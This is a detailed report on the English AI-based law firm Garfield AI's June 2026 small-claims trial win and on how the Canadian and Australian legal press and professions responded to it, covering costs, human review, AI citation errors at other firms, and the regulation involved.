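# Reactions in Canada and Australia to Garfield AI's English court win

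## The case Garfield AI won and what the judgment settled

Garfield AI, run by Garfield.Law Ltd, is an English law firm that uses software to recover small unpaid debts. In June 2026 the firm announced that one of its users, the freelance HR consultant Tamires Camal Taquidir, had won £7,000 at a trial in London with court papers that the software had prepared. Legal publications in Canada and Australia asked what the widely reported win meant for their own lawyers and regulators. Neither country appears to have licensed a firm of this kind; Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) made the same point about Australia. The English case was a more ordinary lawsuit than the headlines suggested, and anyone deciding whether to allow such a firm in either country first needs to know what happened in it.

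### The firm and its founders

Philip Young, the chief executive, is a solicitor, the kind of English lawyer who prepares cases that a barrister usually argues in court. He qualified in 1999, co-founded the London litigation firm Cooke, Young & Keidan, and retired from it in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Young told the Law Gazette in 2025 that he had time to play with ChatGPT, and that the jump in ability with GPT-4 a year later persuaded him to build something. He chose small debts because a self-employed relative was frustrated with chasing them. His co-founder Daniel Long, now chief technology officer, was working on a PhD in quantum physics at the time. Stanford Law School's *Garfield AI*, an entry in its index of legal technology companies, dates the company to 2023 and places it in Tunbridge Wells, south-east of London.

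A user uploads invoices and any contract, and software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text, drafts the letters and court papers. According to Wooff (2026) in *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, the user approves each document before it goes out and pays a flat fee for it. Young said in Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* that about three-fifths of the early users were not lawyers, and that they ranged from sole traders to very large companies. More than a dozen law firms also used the service.

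The firm may do this work because it has authorisation from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. Authorisation permits a firm, rather than an individual, to provide regulated legal services. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence to 14 March 2025 and names Young as head of both legal practice and finance. The SRA announced the decision that May and called Garfield the first "purely AI-based firm" it had approved.

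### How a small claim runs in England

English courts send most money claims of up to £10,000 to the small claims track, a simplified procedure for people who may have no lawyer. The County Court, which hears most civil cases in England and Wales, handles these claims. Fraser Dawbarns' *Debt Recovery (Up to £100,000)*, a solicitors' price page, lists the stages of a debt claim: a letter of claim, the issue of proceedings, a defence, allocation to a track, exchange of documents, witness statements, negotiation and trial. Few debts reach trial. Some debtors pay when the letter arrives, and if a debtor ignores the claim, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which the court can grant without a hearing.

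The small claims rule on costs deters many claimants. In larger English cases the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal bill, but on the small claims track the loser normally repays only the court fees and a few fixed sums. A claimant who hires a solicitor for a small claim therefore generally bears that expense even after winning. Max Engel's *Court Claims*, one solicitor's price list, gives a charge of £2,000 plus £400 in tax for a claim between £5,001 and £10,000, with the court fee on top. For a £5,001 claim, the solicitor's bill including tax would be nearly half the debt. In making the case for his firm, Young argues that businesses write off money they are owed because of charges like these.

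### From a bar in Kensington to a courtroom in Wandsworth

Taquidir had done HR work for a hospitality business and said it owed her fees. Her claim rested on an oral agreement allegedly made at a bar in Kensington some years earlier, according to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that later supplied her advocate. She turned to Garfield after trying and failing to settle the matter directly.

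The software first produced a letter before claim, a formal demand that gives the debtor a last chance to pay. When the client still refused, the software drafted the particulars of claim, which state what the claimant is owed and why, and the firm issued proceedings. The client then hired solicitors and filed a defence and a counterclaim against Taquidir. The Lawyer Portal (2026), a careers site for aspiring lawyers, puts the counterclaim at £1,500. Taquidir could now lose money as well as go unpaid, and in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* she described the move as meant to intimidate her.

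Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* gives the fullest list of what followed. Garfield's software analysed the counterclaim and drafted the response. It completed the directions questionnaire, a form in which each side gives the court the practical details it needs to choose a track and set a timetable. It then drafted four witness statements, the written evidence on which the other side may question each witness, and assembled the trial bundle, the indexed file of documents used by everyone in the courtroom. One Essex Court adds that the firm also dealt with disclosure, in which the parties show each other their documents. The witness statements probably mattered most, because the dispute was about a conversation in a bar. Young had said in 2025 that he was checking every output himself. Press coverage later became confused about how far anyone had checked these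 documents.

Parties on the small claims track often speak for themselves at the hearing. Taquidir decided not to, and at this stage people took over from the AI. Young rang the clerks at One Essex Court, chambers he knew from his years in City litigation, and asked for the names of junior barristers. Taquidir chose Dominic Li, who was in his first year as a full member there, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial.

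The hearing lasted three hours, with a barrister on each side. ThePrint, citing The Telegraph, reports that there were seven witnesses. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, Young compared this with the usual small claim, which has a one-hour hearing and an immediate ruling. The comparison is fair, as the case was long and hard-fought for its size. Much therefore depended on cross-examination, which Li conducted. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* quotes Li calling the papers "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". Li also described the advocacy as "a fundamentally human exercise". A commentary by the law firm Foot Anstey, *Garfield AI’s first court victory*, concluded that this "was not autonomous litigation", and the other accounts don't contradict it.

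Press reports disagree about when the case was heard and decided. Computer Weekly and HR Leader's *AI lawyer helps HR consultant win court case in legal first* (2026) date the hearing to 14 May 2026. The judge reserved judgment, meaning that she gave her decision later. The Law Gazette puts the award in June, while PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts the ruling in May. She could have ruled in the remaining seventeen days of May, but the date cannot be confirmed without the judgment itself. The firm announced the win on Monday 22 June, as Vioque (2026) reported that evening in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*. Several outlets then conflated these events. Australasian Lawyer reported on 23 June that Garfield had beaten its opponents in open court "last week", and The Lawyer Portal dated the hearing to 22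 June.

### What the judge decided

The court had to decide whether Taquidir and the business had made an agreement and, if so, on what terms. English law generally enforces a spoken contract as it does a written one, if the claimant can show it is more likely than not that the parties made it. The two sides gave conflicting accounts. The judge found for Taquidir, awarded her the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. According to The Lawyer Portal, the original debt was about £5,000 and interest made up the rest. That would fit an agreement several years old, but the article gives the wrong trial date.

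The court has not published the judgment, so nobody outside the case can read why she won. The judge may have relied on a document in the bundle or found one witness more believable than another. Both explanations are consistent with what the participants have made public, but they would support very different views of how much the software contributed.

According to Young, the judge did not comment on the use of AI. He told Legal Futures that she "must have been aware" of Garfield, whose name was "all over the court papers", and he took the lack of comment as a compliment. Her silence is weak evidence of approval, because a judge in a small claim rules on what the parties dispute, and no account of the trial mentions the defendant objecting to how the other side had prepared its papers. It does suggest that the documents caused no trouble large enough to remark on. That is a modest point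 in Garfield's favour at a time when other judges were reprimanding lawyers for citing cases that AI systems had invented, though the account comes from the winning side.

The decision would not have set a precedent even if the judge had praised Garfield AI. In England, decisions of the higher courts bind the courts below them, but a County Court decision binds no other court, and another County Court judge could decide the other way on identical facts. Courts in Canada and Australia have even less reason to follow it. They sometimes follow English decisions because they find the reasoning persuasive, but this decision has no published reasoning.

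The only "precedent" here is therefore the SRA's approval, which came fourteen months before the hearing. The licence already covered the conduct of litigation, meaning formally running a case, which English law reserves to authorised people and firms. The verdict did not widen that permission, which Garfield AI would have kept even after a defeat.

Garfield had also succeeded in court before the trial. Boussias Events' *Philip Young*, a speaker biography, credits the software with being the first regulated AI tool to start proceedings and obtain court judgments, and lists the Wandsworth win separately as a later event. Those earlier judgments may well have been default judgments, which require no contest. One Essex Court accordingly claims only that, as far as it knows, no regulated AI firm had previously helped a client win a *contested* trial. Young makes the bolder claim that this was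 the first trial won by "an AI lawyer against human opposition", and the Law Gazette noted that some people doubted the firm's claim to a world first. The Gazette's diary column also tried to interview Garfield through the chat box on its website, and was first told that the assistant was not a lawyer and could not give legal advice.

### Payment and appeal

No published account states that the business has paid the £7,000. The judgment orders it to pay, but claimants sometimes have to go back to court to enforce a judgment, for example by sending bailiffs. HR Leader reports only that the court ordered payment. One Essex Court writes that Taquidir "recovered the sum claimed in full", but lawyers also use "recover" to mean winning an award, and the chambers' sentence is about the judgment.

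There is no sign of an appeal. Shortly after the announcement, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that there was no public indication that the defendant planned one, and The Lawyer Portal's account in late August does not mention any. The losing party in a small claim needs permission to appeal and normally has 21 days from the decision to ask for it. That period had ended by late July, whichever of the two reported dates for the judgment is correct. A late application would need the court's permission, so the result is very probably final.

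### What the £400 covered

Nearly every report said that Taquidir had paid about £400, and many contrasted this with the losing side's use of a solicitor and barrister. The comparison is misleading because she had a barrister too. Computer Weekly more precisely reported that she paid around £400 "in Garfield AI fees". The Lawyer Portal gives the sum as £400 "plus disbursements", which are payments a law firm makes to others on a client's behalf, and names the two court fees for a claim of this size.

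| Cost to the claimant | Amount | Part of the £400? |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield's fees for preparing the case | about £400 | Yes |
| Court fee to start a claim of £5,000.01 to £10,000 | £455 | No, according to The Lawyer Portal |
| Court fee for the hearing | £345 | No, according to The Lawyer Portal |
| Barrister's fee | undisclosed | Probably not |

On these figures, Taquidir had to find about £1,200 before paying for any advocacy. As the winner, she could expect to recover the £800 in court fees from the defendant. Neither Garfield nor Li's chambers has said what the barrister's fee was or who paid it. English lawyers ordinarily treat that fee as a disbursement, which would put it outside the £400. One Legal Cheek reader remarked that £400 in total would leave very little for the barrister. Another reasoned that either Garfield had absorbed the fee, which would be hard to sustain as a business,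 or Li had worked for very little. Either way, £400 is the price of preparing the case with Garfield, not the full price of taking a disputed debt to trial.

Judging by the firm's list prices, most of the £400 probably paid for the stages after the defence. Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the firm's entry in the accounting company's app store, lists a reminder to the debtor from £2 and a letter before claim for £7.50, both before tax. PYMNTS reports claim forms from £50. Together, these earlier steps come to about £60. The firm also advertises that users who win can recover its fees from the debtor, but whether this judge awarded them is unreported.

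### The firm's own figures

When it announced the win, Garfield said users had started more than 600 claims on its platform and that it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them in just over a year. The claims ranged from about £30 to £10,000, and most settled before trial. Several outlets reported the total as £500,000 recovered, but a dispute can also be resolved by a compromise for part of the debt, or perhaps by the user giving up. The firm has not published a breakdown.

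Dividing the two totals gives about £833 for each claim started. That figure reflects the scale of the business, which deals mostly in debts far smaller than Taquidir's, but it is not a success rate. Some claims must still have been running when the firm counted them, and some of the money came in without any court action. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* described in September 2025 how a transport consultancy recovered about £7,000 in invoices after sending a single £7.50 letter. If "claims" means court claims, the £500,000 probably includes debts that never became one. If it means every matter a user opened, the number that reached a court is unknown.

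A regulator would also want to know how many users lost, how many dropped out and how many won judgments that the debtor never paid, but none of those figures are public. No newer totals had appeared by late 2026. The Lawyer Portal repeated the June numbers on 28 August and reported that visits to the firm's website rose by more than 1,100% after the ruling. The Xero entry, which by then mentioned the trial win, advertises the service as roughly ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm but doesn't give the number of claims or recoveries. Its five-star rating is based on three reviews, one posted under the name Philip Young.

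## What the Canadian and Australian legal press said

The legal press in Canada and Australia reacted to Garfield's announcement within days and then published little more about it. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026), published in Canadian Lawyer on 22 June 2026, urged the Canadian profession to take note. Australasian Lawyer ran Owens's version for Australian readers the next day, with many of the same sentences. On 24 June, *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026), in Australia's Lawyers Weekly, relayed the founders' statements with little comment. The fourth article, *AI law firm’s win at trial signals shift for Queensland*, appeared by early July in QLS Proctor, the Queensland Law Society's magazine. It is the only one that discusses in any detail whether such a firm could operate under local law. The four articles therefore contain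 about two independent assessments, one by Owens and one in Proctor.

Little coverage has followed. Insolvency Insider Canada's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* summarizes Owens in one paragraph, and HR Leader carried nearly the same text as Lawyers Weekly. In late September, Law360 Canada's *Legal experts explore risks and benefits of AI’s growing role* covered an event held by Clio, which sells management software to law firms. Industry leaders there said that AI could lower the cost of legal services but could not replace human judgment and client relationships. They discussed the use of AI inside Canadian firms, not the English case.

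No regulator or bar association in either country appears to have commented on the win by early December 2026. The closest is the article in *Proctor*, which a professional body publishes, but it is not a formal position. Some Australians had shown an interest in Garfield well before the trial. On the firm's own podcast, *Litigating AI*, Young said enquiries had come from Australia, among other places, since the launch in May 2025, but he did not say who sent them.

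### Whether AI has become a competitor

Canadian lawyers, in Owens's account, prefer to describe AI as a tool they use, not a service that competes with them. Garfield does not fit that description, because it sells legal work directly to the public under its own licence. Owens calls the trial a proof of concept. Software at a regulated firm did the preparation a lawyer would otherwise have done, the opponent had lawyers, and a judge decided the outcome. Owens does not expect the verdict to bring such a firm to Canada immediately, but thinks the question of when one will arrive has become more concrete.

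Some of the article's other evidence fits this argument poorly. Owens cites a US$500 million plan by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis to build its own AI platform, a deal between the law firm Freshfields and the AI developer Anthropic, and a new internal tool at the Canadian firm Lavery. These are law firms buying or building tools for their own lawyers, the arrangement Owens believes is under pressure. The spending is good evidence that lawyers value AI, but much weaker evidence that clients will leave them for an AI firm.

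Young denies that Garfield took work from anyone. He told Legal Futures that Taquidir could not afford lawyers, so without Garfield there would have been no case, and that the claim created work for the defendant's solicitors and for both barristers. Young has a commercial reason to reassure the profession. In *Garfield Law*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview from August 2025, he said law firms made up a sizeable part of the platform's users, some chasing their own unpaid bills and some acting for clients. His account is still plausible for a disputed £7,000 claim, given the small claims rule on costs.

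Competition is more likely in routine work that law firms already do at a profit. Pranav Srivastava, a partner at a New Delhi firm, made this point to the International Bar Association two months before the announcement. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he expects the volume of process-driven work to fall, and with it a steady source of billable hours. Sönke Lund, who chairs one of the association's working groups on AI, sees competitive pressure in the same rule-based areas but does not think the traditional firm is about to disappear. Debt recovery is work of this kind, and plenty of English solicitors advertise fixed prices for it. Garfield's public figures do not show how many of its users had previously paid a solicitor for the same job, so it is unclear whether the firm mainly takes those solicitors' clients or mainly serves people who would otherwise have given up.

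### £400 against £7,000

Owens emphasizes the price more than Young's language about access to justice. A firm that charges £2 for a letter and £50 to file a claim had, in Owens's words, "outworked a conventionally staffed legal team in open court". The Australian version makes the same case, says the country has "no shortage" of disputes in which legal costs make recovery uneconomic, and concludes that the arithmetic is hard to dispute. Robbie converts the £400 to about A$750.

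The arithmetic needs some correction. The £400 was only Garfield's own charge, and the comparison assumes a win, but a claimant has to decide whether to sue before she knows the result. A better test is how likely she must be to win for the claim to be worth bringing.

Suppose the claimant pays £400 to Garfield and £800 in court fees, and if she wins, the defendant pays the £7,000 and refunds the court fees. A win leaves her £6,600 better off and a loss leaves her £1,200 worse off. On average she breaks even if her chance of winning is 1,200 ÷ 7,800, or about 15%. With a counterclaim for £1,500, the amount reported in Taquidir's case, losing both the claim and the counterclaim would leave her £2,700 worse off, and the break-even chance rises to 2,700 ÷ 9,300, or about 29%. The barrister's fee would raise both percentages, as would any doubt about whether the defendant could pay.

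Owens's point still holds after this correction, since a claimant with middling prospects could still sensibly go ahead. But low prices also make weak claims worth bringing, and defendants have to answer them. The business that Taquidir sued paid for a solicitor and a barrister, and under the costs rule it would normally have had to pay that bill itself even if it had won. In the American Arbitration Association interview, Young acknowledged that claims which would not otherwise exist also create work for the defendant's side, and he presented this as good news for lawyers. A small business that receives a poor claim would see it differently. Owens and Robbie discuss defendants only as the party that lost.

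It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the win. Garfield did not outwork anyone "in open court", because the barrister, Dominic Li, did all the work there. A reader commenting on the Legal Cheek report argued that the real cause of the win was hiring a highly qualified barrister from a leading set of chambers for a small County Court claim. No judgment has been published, so neither the reader nor Owens can show whether the software or the barrister mattered more.

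### Proctor's more cautious reading

Proctor's headline announces a "shift for Queensland", but the article is much more cautious. It is also the most careful of the four about evidence. Its notes say that neither of the two main free databases of English judgments contained the decision on 23 June, that the claim number is not public, and that the facts come from British news reports and the firm's website. The other three articles do not mention that the judgment is unpublished.

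The article also describes the technology more precisely than Owens, who writes that Garfield had "a chatbot". Proctor explains that Garfield combines language models, which talk to the user and do the bespoke drafting, with expert systems, which produce most of the documents using fixed rules and templates. Proctor thinks a heavily automated service is more workable when it is built this way and handles only a narrow range of legal problems, but accepts that it will still make mistakes. Young gave a similar description in the American Arbitration Association interview, saying that the expert system was in charge and limited what the language models could do. He added that press descriptions of Garfield as an "AI company" did it a slight disservice.

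Proctor's answer to whether the model would fit Queensland is "to an extent, yes". In theory, a properly constituted law practice may automate as much of its work as it likes, provided a responsible lawyer supervises that work. Supervision is the obstacle, because Australian solicitors owe duties of competence, independence and honesty to the court, which Proctor thinks would make it difficult for a firm to supply claims and responses without a person in the process. Someone who knew both the facts and the law would have to review the evidence and the draft before the client received it. The possible exception is a self-service arrangement in which the firm agrees to do only a limited part of the job.

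Proctor's sequence differs from the safeguard Garfield advertises most, which is that the user approves every document. A freelancer can tell whether a witness statement describes the right conversation in the right bar, but she is much less able to tell whether it leaves out something she needs to prove. Lawyers review statements partly to catch such omissions.

Despite these difficulties, Proctor accepts that Taquidir would probably have had to give up on recovering her money without a firm that could prepare the claim at this price, and that a carefully built process can be consistent with professional ethics. It also finds more enthusiasm for automation among English judges and the British government than in Australia, where caution and a focus on errors still predominate, especially in New South Wales. It adds that a simple debt claim is a poor guide to complex or novel litigation. Even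 so, the article advises Queensland solicitors to adapt or see their pool of work shrink each year. Proctor and Owens therefore largely agree about the commercial threat, but they differ on how close it is, because Proctor treats supervision as a practical barrier and Owens mentions human checking mainly in connection with false citations.

### Whether a lawyer checked the papers

Owens writes that Garfield prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement", and the Australian version repeats the phrase. Robbie reports that the firm won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". Two days earlier, Legal Cheek had used almost the same sentence, with "handling" instead of "overseeing". The difference matters because a lawyer who reads and approves a finished draft has overseen the work without handling much of it. HRD's *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her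 case. Now what?*, written for American human resources managers, went further and said that no human lawyer had been involved "at any stage" of the drafting.

Young's statements do not support these versions. In 2025 he told Legal Futures, in *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, that he was following live claims through the system and watching every document it generated. Once he was confident in the results, he planned to switch to a "risk-based sampling approach", in which a person would check only some documents. That August, a host of the American Arbitration Association podcast introduced him as the named solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. This is weaker evidence because the description was the host's, but Young then said that he was personally accountable to the regulator and the courts for how Garfield worked.

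The most useful statement, and the last before the trial, appears in Thomas's article of 20 April 2026, published less than four weeks before the hearing. Young says that when language models create a document, a lawyer checks it before the firm issues it. He adds that the lawyer rarely has to change anything, and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit" before long. This prediction about where the firm is heading makes sense only if a human was still in the loop when he made it.

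If the firm followed this practice in Taquidir's case, a lawyer read at least some of her papers, most likely the four witness statements. A language model probably wrote much of their text, because a fixed template cannot supply one person's memory of a conversation. Young's assurance covers documents that language models create, so a standard form that the expert system filled in from the user's answers might have gone out without a lawyer reading it.

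Before the trial, Young, a lawyer, also asked the barristers' clerks for names of advocates. This was a small part of preparing the case, but the choice of advocate may have affected the result. It also makes the phrase "without any human lawyer involvement" wrong if the phrase covers everything before the hearing.

Proctor says the extent to which solicitors or paralegals took part behind the scenes "is not known", and that is still true for this case. It is reasonable to conclude that software drafted the papers and that the firm's stated practice was for a lawyer to check those written by language models. There is no public evidence of who checked Taquidir's documents, how long it took, or whether the checker changed anything. The firm has also not said whether it had begun sampling. Slaughter and May, summarising the case for its clients, likewise relied on what Garfield had made public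 about the preparation.

Owens's larger argument depends on whether a lawyer read everything of substance, and that information is missing. If a lawyer did, Garfield was a law firm with an unusually fast drafting system, which is close to the "tool" that Canadian lawyers already accept. If no lawyer did, the case was a more radical experiment, but it would fall short of the review that Proctor thinks Queensland solicitors must carry out. It would also be hard to reconcile with the position of the Law Society of Ontario, which Owens reports requires independent human verification of AI output. The price also depends on whether a lawyer read the documents, because a fee of about £400 would have to cover the time needed to read four witness statements and a response to a counterclaim carefully.

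Young said that lawyers seldom change Garfield's drafts. This may be because the drafts are very good, or because reviewers have stopped looking closely at drafts that usually seem fine. To find out which, someone would have to plant known errors in a set of documents and count how many the reviewers caught. In the American Arbitration Association interview, Young's co-founder Daniel Long described extensive testing of the software, including simulated users with simulated debts, but he did not mention testing human reviewers this way.

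### The two warnings and their dates

Owens sets Garfield's success beside two embarrassing failures at large law firms. Both happened, but several of the details are wrong.

The American firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion cited invented cases and misquoted authorities, and AI had produced some of these errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that opposing lawyers spotted the problems. The firm then sent the judge an apology with a schedule of dozens of corrections. Its manual already required lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently, and its training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers on the case had not followed those rules, and the firm's ordinary citation check also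 missed the errors.

The failure at Pinsent Masons began with a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases and release him from liability for them, because he was changing firms. The judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. According to Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, a junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI program, which produced made-up text for an insolvency rule. The program's output then included a warning to check the wording against the official source, but there is no sign that the solicitor did so. The firm sent the made-up text to the court as if it were the rule.

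A partner and a senior associate had approved the letter without checking the quotation. The partner took the text at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it. Neither knew that the junior solicitor had used AI. When the judge could not find the rule, the firm sent a second letter claiming that the words were a summary and not intended as a direct quotation. The judge found this explanation impossible to accept. Owens's statement that the letters "twice misquoted insolvency legislation" omits the more serious fault, which was that the firm gave the court a misleading account of its mistake. The judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate, and left further action to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself.

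| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Pinsent Masons sends the court the invented rule |
| 9 April | Sullivan & Cromwell files its motion |
| 14 April | Date of Pinsent Masons' misleading explanation |
| 18 April | Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to the court |
| 14 May | Reported date of Taquidir's hearing |
| 22 May | The court publishes its criticism of Pinsent Masons |
| 22 June | Garfield announces its win |

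Owens places Sullivan & Cromwell's disclosure in "the same week Garfield won its trial" and the reprimand of Pinsent Masons some weeks before that. The apology came nearly four weeks before the hearing and more than nine weeks before the announcement, and the reprimand came eight days after the hearing. Canadian Lawyer had itself published the correct dates for Sullivan & Cromwell in Wilbur's report of 22 April. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026), published a day earlier, gave the same date for the letter.

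Owens also refers to "the June 22 trial", although the same article correctly puts the hearing in the previous month. HRD wrongly dated the court's decision to 22 June, the day of the announcement. Owens is also wrong that the counterclaim forced the matter to court, because Garfield had issued proceedings before the defendant responded. In both articles, Owens calls Garfield the only AI-only firm with an English licence, but Thomas had reported two months earlier that a second firm, LawFairy, had been authorised. These slips make the articles an unreliable source for the chronology in a regulatory briefing.

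The two failures are more relevant to Garfield than Owens's brief mention suggests. Both firms required a person to check the output, yet both sent false material to a court. A promise that a lawyer reviews each document is therefore reliable only if the lawyer reads it carefully. Garfield has one advantage because, as Proctor notes, its software does not cite case law, the area in which language models most often invent authority. That restriction would have prevented the false cases in New York, but not necessarily the error at Pinsent Masons, where the program invented a rule.

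### How law firms govern their own use of AI

Australasian Lawyer also points to the controls that Australian firms are adopting. Its main example is Clayton Utz, a large commercial firm that in June 2026 became the first in the country to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and controls that govern an organisation's use of AI.

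An outside auditor examines an organisation's AI management system before the organisation receives an ISO 42001 certificate. In its announcement of 9 June, Clayton Utz (2026) said the certificate recognised the firm's formal governance structures, clear lines of accountability and processes for finding and reducing risks. Simon Newcomb, the firm's head of AI, said clients and insurers were increasingly asking how the firm managed those risks. In Australasian Lawyer's *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*, he described a policy of grounding queries in reliable data, checking citations and taking responsibility for the output.

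The certificate does not guarantee any particular document or piece of software. *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, a guide from the certification company TÜV NORD, says the standard deals with governance inside an organisation and does not specify how an individual AI system should be designed. The certificate is also not a licence to practise law. Sullivan & Cromwell already had written policies and compulsory training before its April motion, and an audit confirming that these existed would not necessarily have stopped busy lawyers from ignoring them.

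In its published principles, Clayton Utz commits its lawyers to assessing AI outputs independently and to using their own judgement when AI supports their advice. A firm on Garfield's model could seek the same certificate, since the standard is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. But it would have more trouble adopting those principles if it stopped checking most of its documents.

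MinterEllison, another large Australian firm, is a weaker example of restraint. MinterEllison (2026) announced on 18 June that Pooyan Asgari, previously chief data officer at the property company Domain Group, would become its first chief AI officer. His job is to lead the firm's AI strategy and spread the technology responsibly through its work, so the appointment is at least as much about using more AI as about controlling it. Australasian Lawyer puts the announcement in the same week as Clayton Utz's certificate, but the two announcements were nine days apart.

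MinterEllison produced better evidence of control after the Garfield coverage had ended. On 9 September it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its AI platforms for legal research, document review and advisory work. Auditors will return every year, and the firm must seek recertification in 2029. Such certificates are not unique to Australia. *Global firm K&L Gates awarded artificial intelligence governance certification* (So, 2026) had reported in March that the international firm K&L Gates held one.

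Owens cites partners at McCarthy Tétrault, Flex Legal Network and Speigel Nichols Fox, who had told Canadian Lawyer that AI produces drafts and summaries faster, but that the senior judgment needed to approve them is as scarce as before. Matthew Peters of McCarthy Tétrault described a document review that would once have taken six hours and now took one. If a partner then spends an hour approving the result, the whole job falls from seven hours to two, but the partner's share rises from a seventh to a half, and any further saving has to come mostly from the partner's hour. These are anecdotes from firms with an interest in showing that senior lawyers still matter, though the same reasoning applies wherever a person must approve the work.

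Garfield faces the same constraint while charging a much smaller fee. If a lawyer reads everything its language models write, that lawyer's reading speed limits how many disputed claims the firm can handle. The sampling Young proposed in 2025 would ease the constraint by leaving most documents unread. Whether that would be safe depends on how often the unread documents contain serious errors, and Garfield has not published an error rate.

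## What the English regulator approved

The SRA licensed a company, Garfield.Law Ltd, and did not give its software any legal status. In its announcement, the SRA used the phrase "purely AI-based firm" but also stated that named, regulated solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards, for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Philip Young holds the main such post, compliance officer for legal practice, and must take all reasonable steps to keep the firm within the regulator's rules.

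### Why English law allowed it

In England, people can do much legal work without a licence, including giving most kinds of legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised or exempt persons. Anyone else who conducts litigation commits a criminal offence, unless they did not know and could not reasonably have known that they were committing one.

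This rule would have applied to Garfield even if it had treated each user as running their own case. The Court of Appeal explained in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) that people without lawyers may conduct their own litigation but may not delegate it to an unauthorised third party. Purely mechanical help, such as posting a claim form, is lawful. The test is whether the helper has taken responsibility for the formal steps, and a company that issues claims for its customers probably has.

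The Act allows regulators to authorise firms as well as individuals. The SRA's register of licensed bodies lists the reserved activities each firm may undertake and the people who head its legal practice and its finances. Non-lawyers can own or manage a licensed body, which suits Garfield AI, a business founded by a solicitor and a physicist and backed by angel investors. Some countries forbid non-lawyer ownership, and India is one of them, according to Thomas.

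The SRA therefore needed neither new legislation nor a special AI licence. It took the same approach in 2026 with LawFairy, a technology-only firm. A spokesperson told Thomas that the SRA had authorised LawFairy like any other law firm.

### The eight-month approval

Young has said that approval took eight months. If that period ended with the licence of 14 March 2025, it began in about July 2024. The SRA announced its decision on 6 May 2025 (San Miguel, 2025, *Authorising the Algorithm*).

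Young told Legal Futures that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) examined the product, the people and the risks. In his American Arbitration Association interview, he suggested several reasons why it was willing to approve the firm. The SRA has a duty to promote access to justice, and it worried that people were already preparing court papers with unregulated chatbots. It also expected other firms to apply eventually. Young's experience in professional discipline helped, because he had designed the software with a solicitor's duties in mind.

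In the same interview, Young recalled the SRA telling him that if the product performed at least as well as a reasonably competent human, that was already more than good enough. The SRA's announcement contains no such standard and no test results. A regulator elsewhere would want to know which human, doing which task, served as the comparison, but Young's recollection is the only public account of the standard.

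Young said that he met the SRA every quarter after it approved the firm, and his co-founder, Daniel Long, described reports that trace how users move through the system. Young had planned a quiet launch of about six months so that some claims could get far through the courts before the public heard of the firm. But the Financial Times found out sooner, and many more people applied to join during the period when the firm and the regulator had intended to watch each claim closely.

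### The published safeguards

The SRA described its safeguards in general terms and did not publish the detailed arrangements behind them.

| Safeguard | What the SRA announced | Details not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Client approval | The system takes a step only after the client approves it | How the firm checks that clients understand what they approve |
| No case law | The system cannot propose relevant cases | What happens when a dispute turns on a precedent |
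| Quality checks | The SRA sought reassurance that the firm had suitable processes | How many documents a lawyer reads, and what error rate is acceptable |
| Confidentiality | The SRA sought the same reassurance | Which company supplies the language model, and on what terms |
| Conflicts of interest | The SRA sought the same reassurance | How the firm compares new debtors with existing users |
| Oversight at launch | Claims receive closer attention at first | When this phase ends and what follows it |
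| Insurance | Every regulated firm must hold minimum cover | How much cover Garfield holds |

Conflicts of interest are a practical problem for a platform with hundreds of business users. A solicitor generally cannot act for both sides of a dispute, and a company that uses Garfield to recover debts from its customers may also owe money to another user. Software can search a client list quickly, but it must match a business's trading name to its registered name.

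The ban on proposing case law matters little in most debt claims, which depend on facts and procedure. It would matter more if a defendant relied on a precedent, since the software could not propose one in reply and a lawyer would have to step in. Insurance protects clients differently, by compensating them after a mistake. The SRA requires it of all regulated firms, not only Garfield.

It is unclear whether two safeguards, client approval and the exclusion of case law, are formal conditions of Garfield's licence. The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had made them conditions of its decision, but the SRA's own announcement described them as features of the system. If they are formal conditions, Garfield cannot drop them without the regulator's agreement. If the SRA merely relied on the firm's description of its product, dropping them might not breach the licence, though the ordinary professional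 rules would still apply.

The announcement also does not indicate whether Garfield would need fresh approval to take on other kinds of claim. Young told Legal Futures that the modular design could accommodate them and named small housing disrepair cases as a possible next step. These cases often involve evidence about a building's condition and a tenant's health, so the checks that suit an invoice would not be enough.

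### How the software handles an invoice

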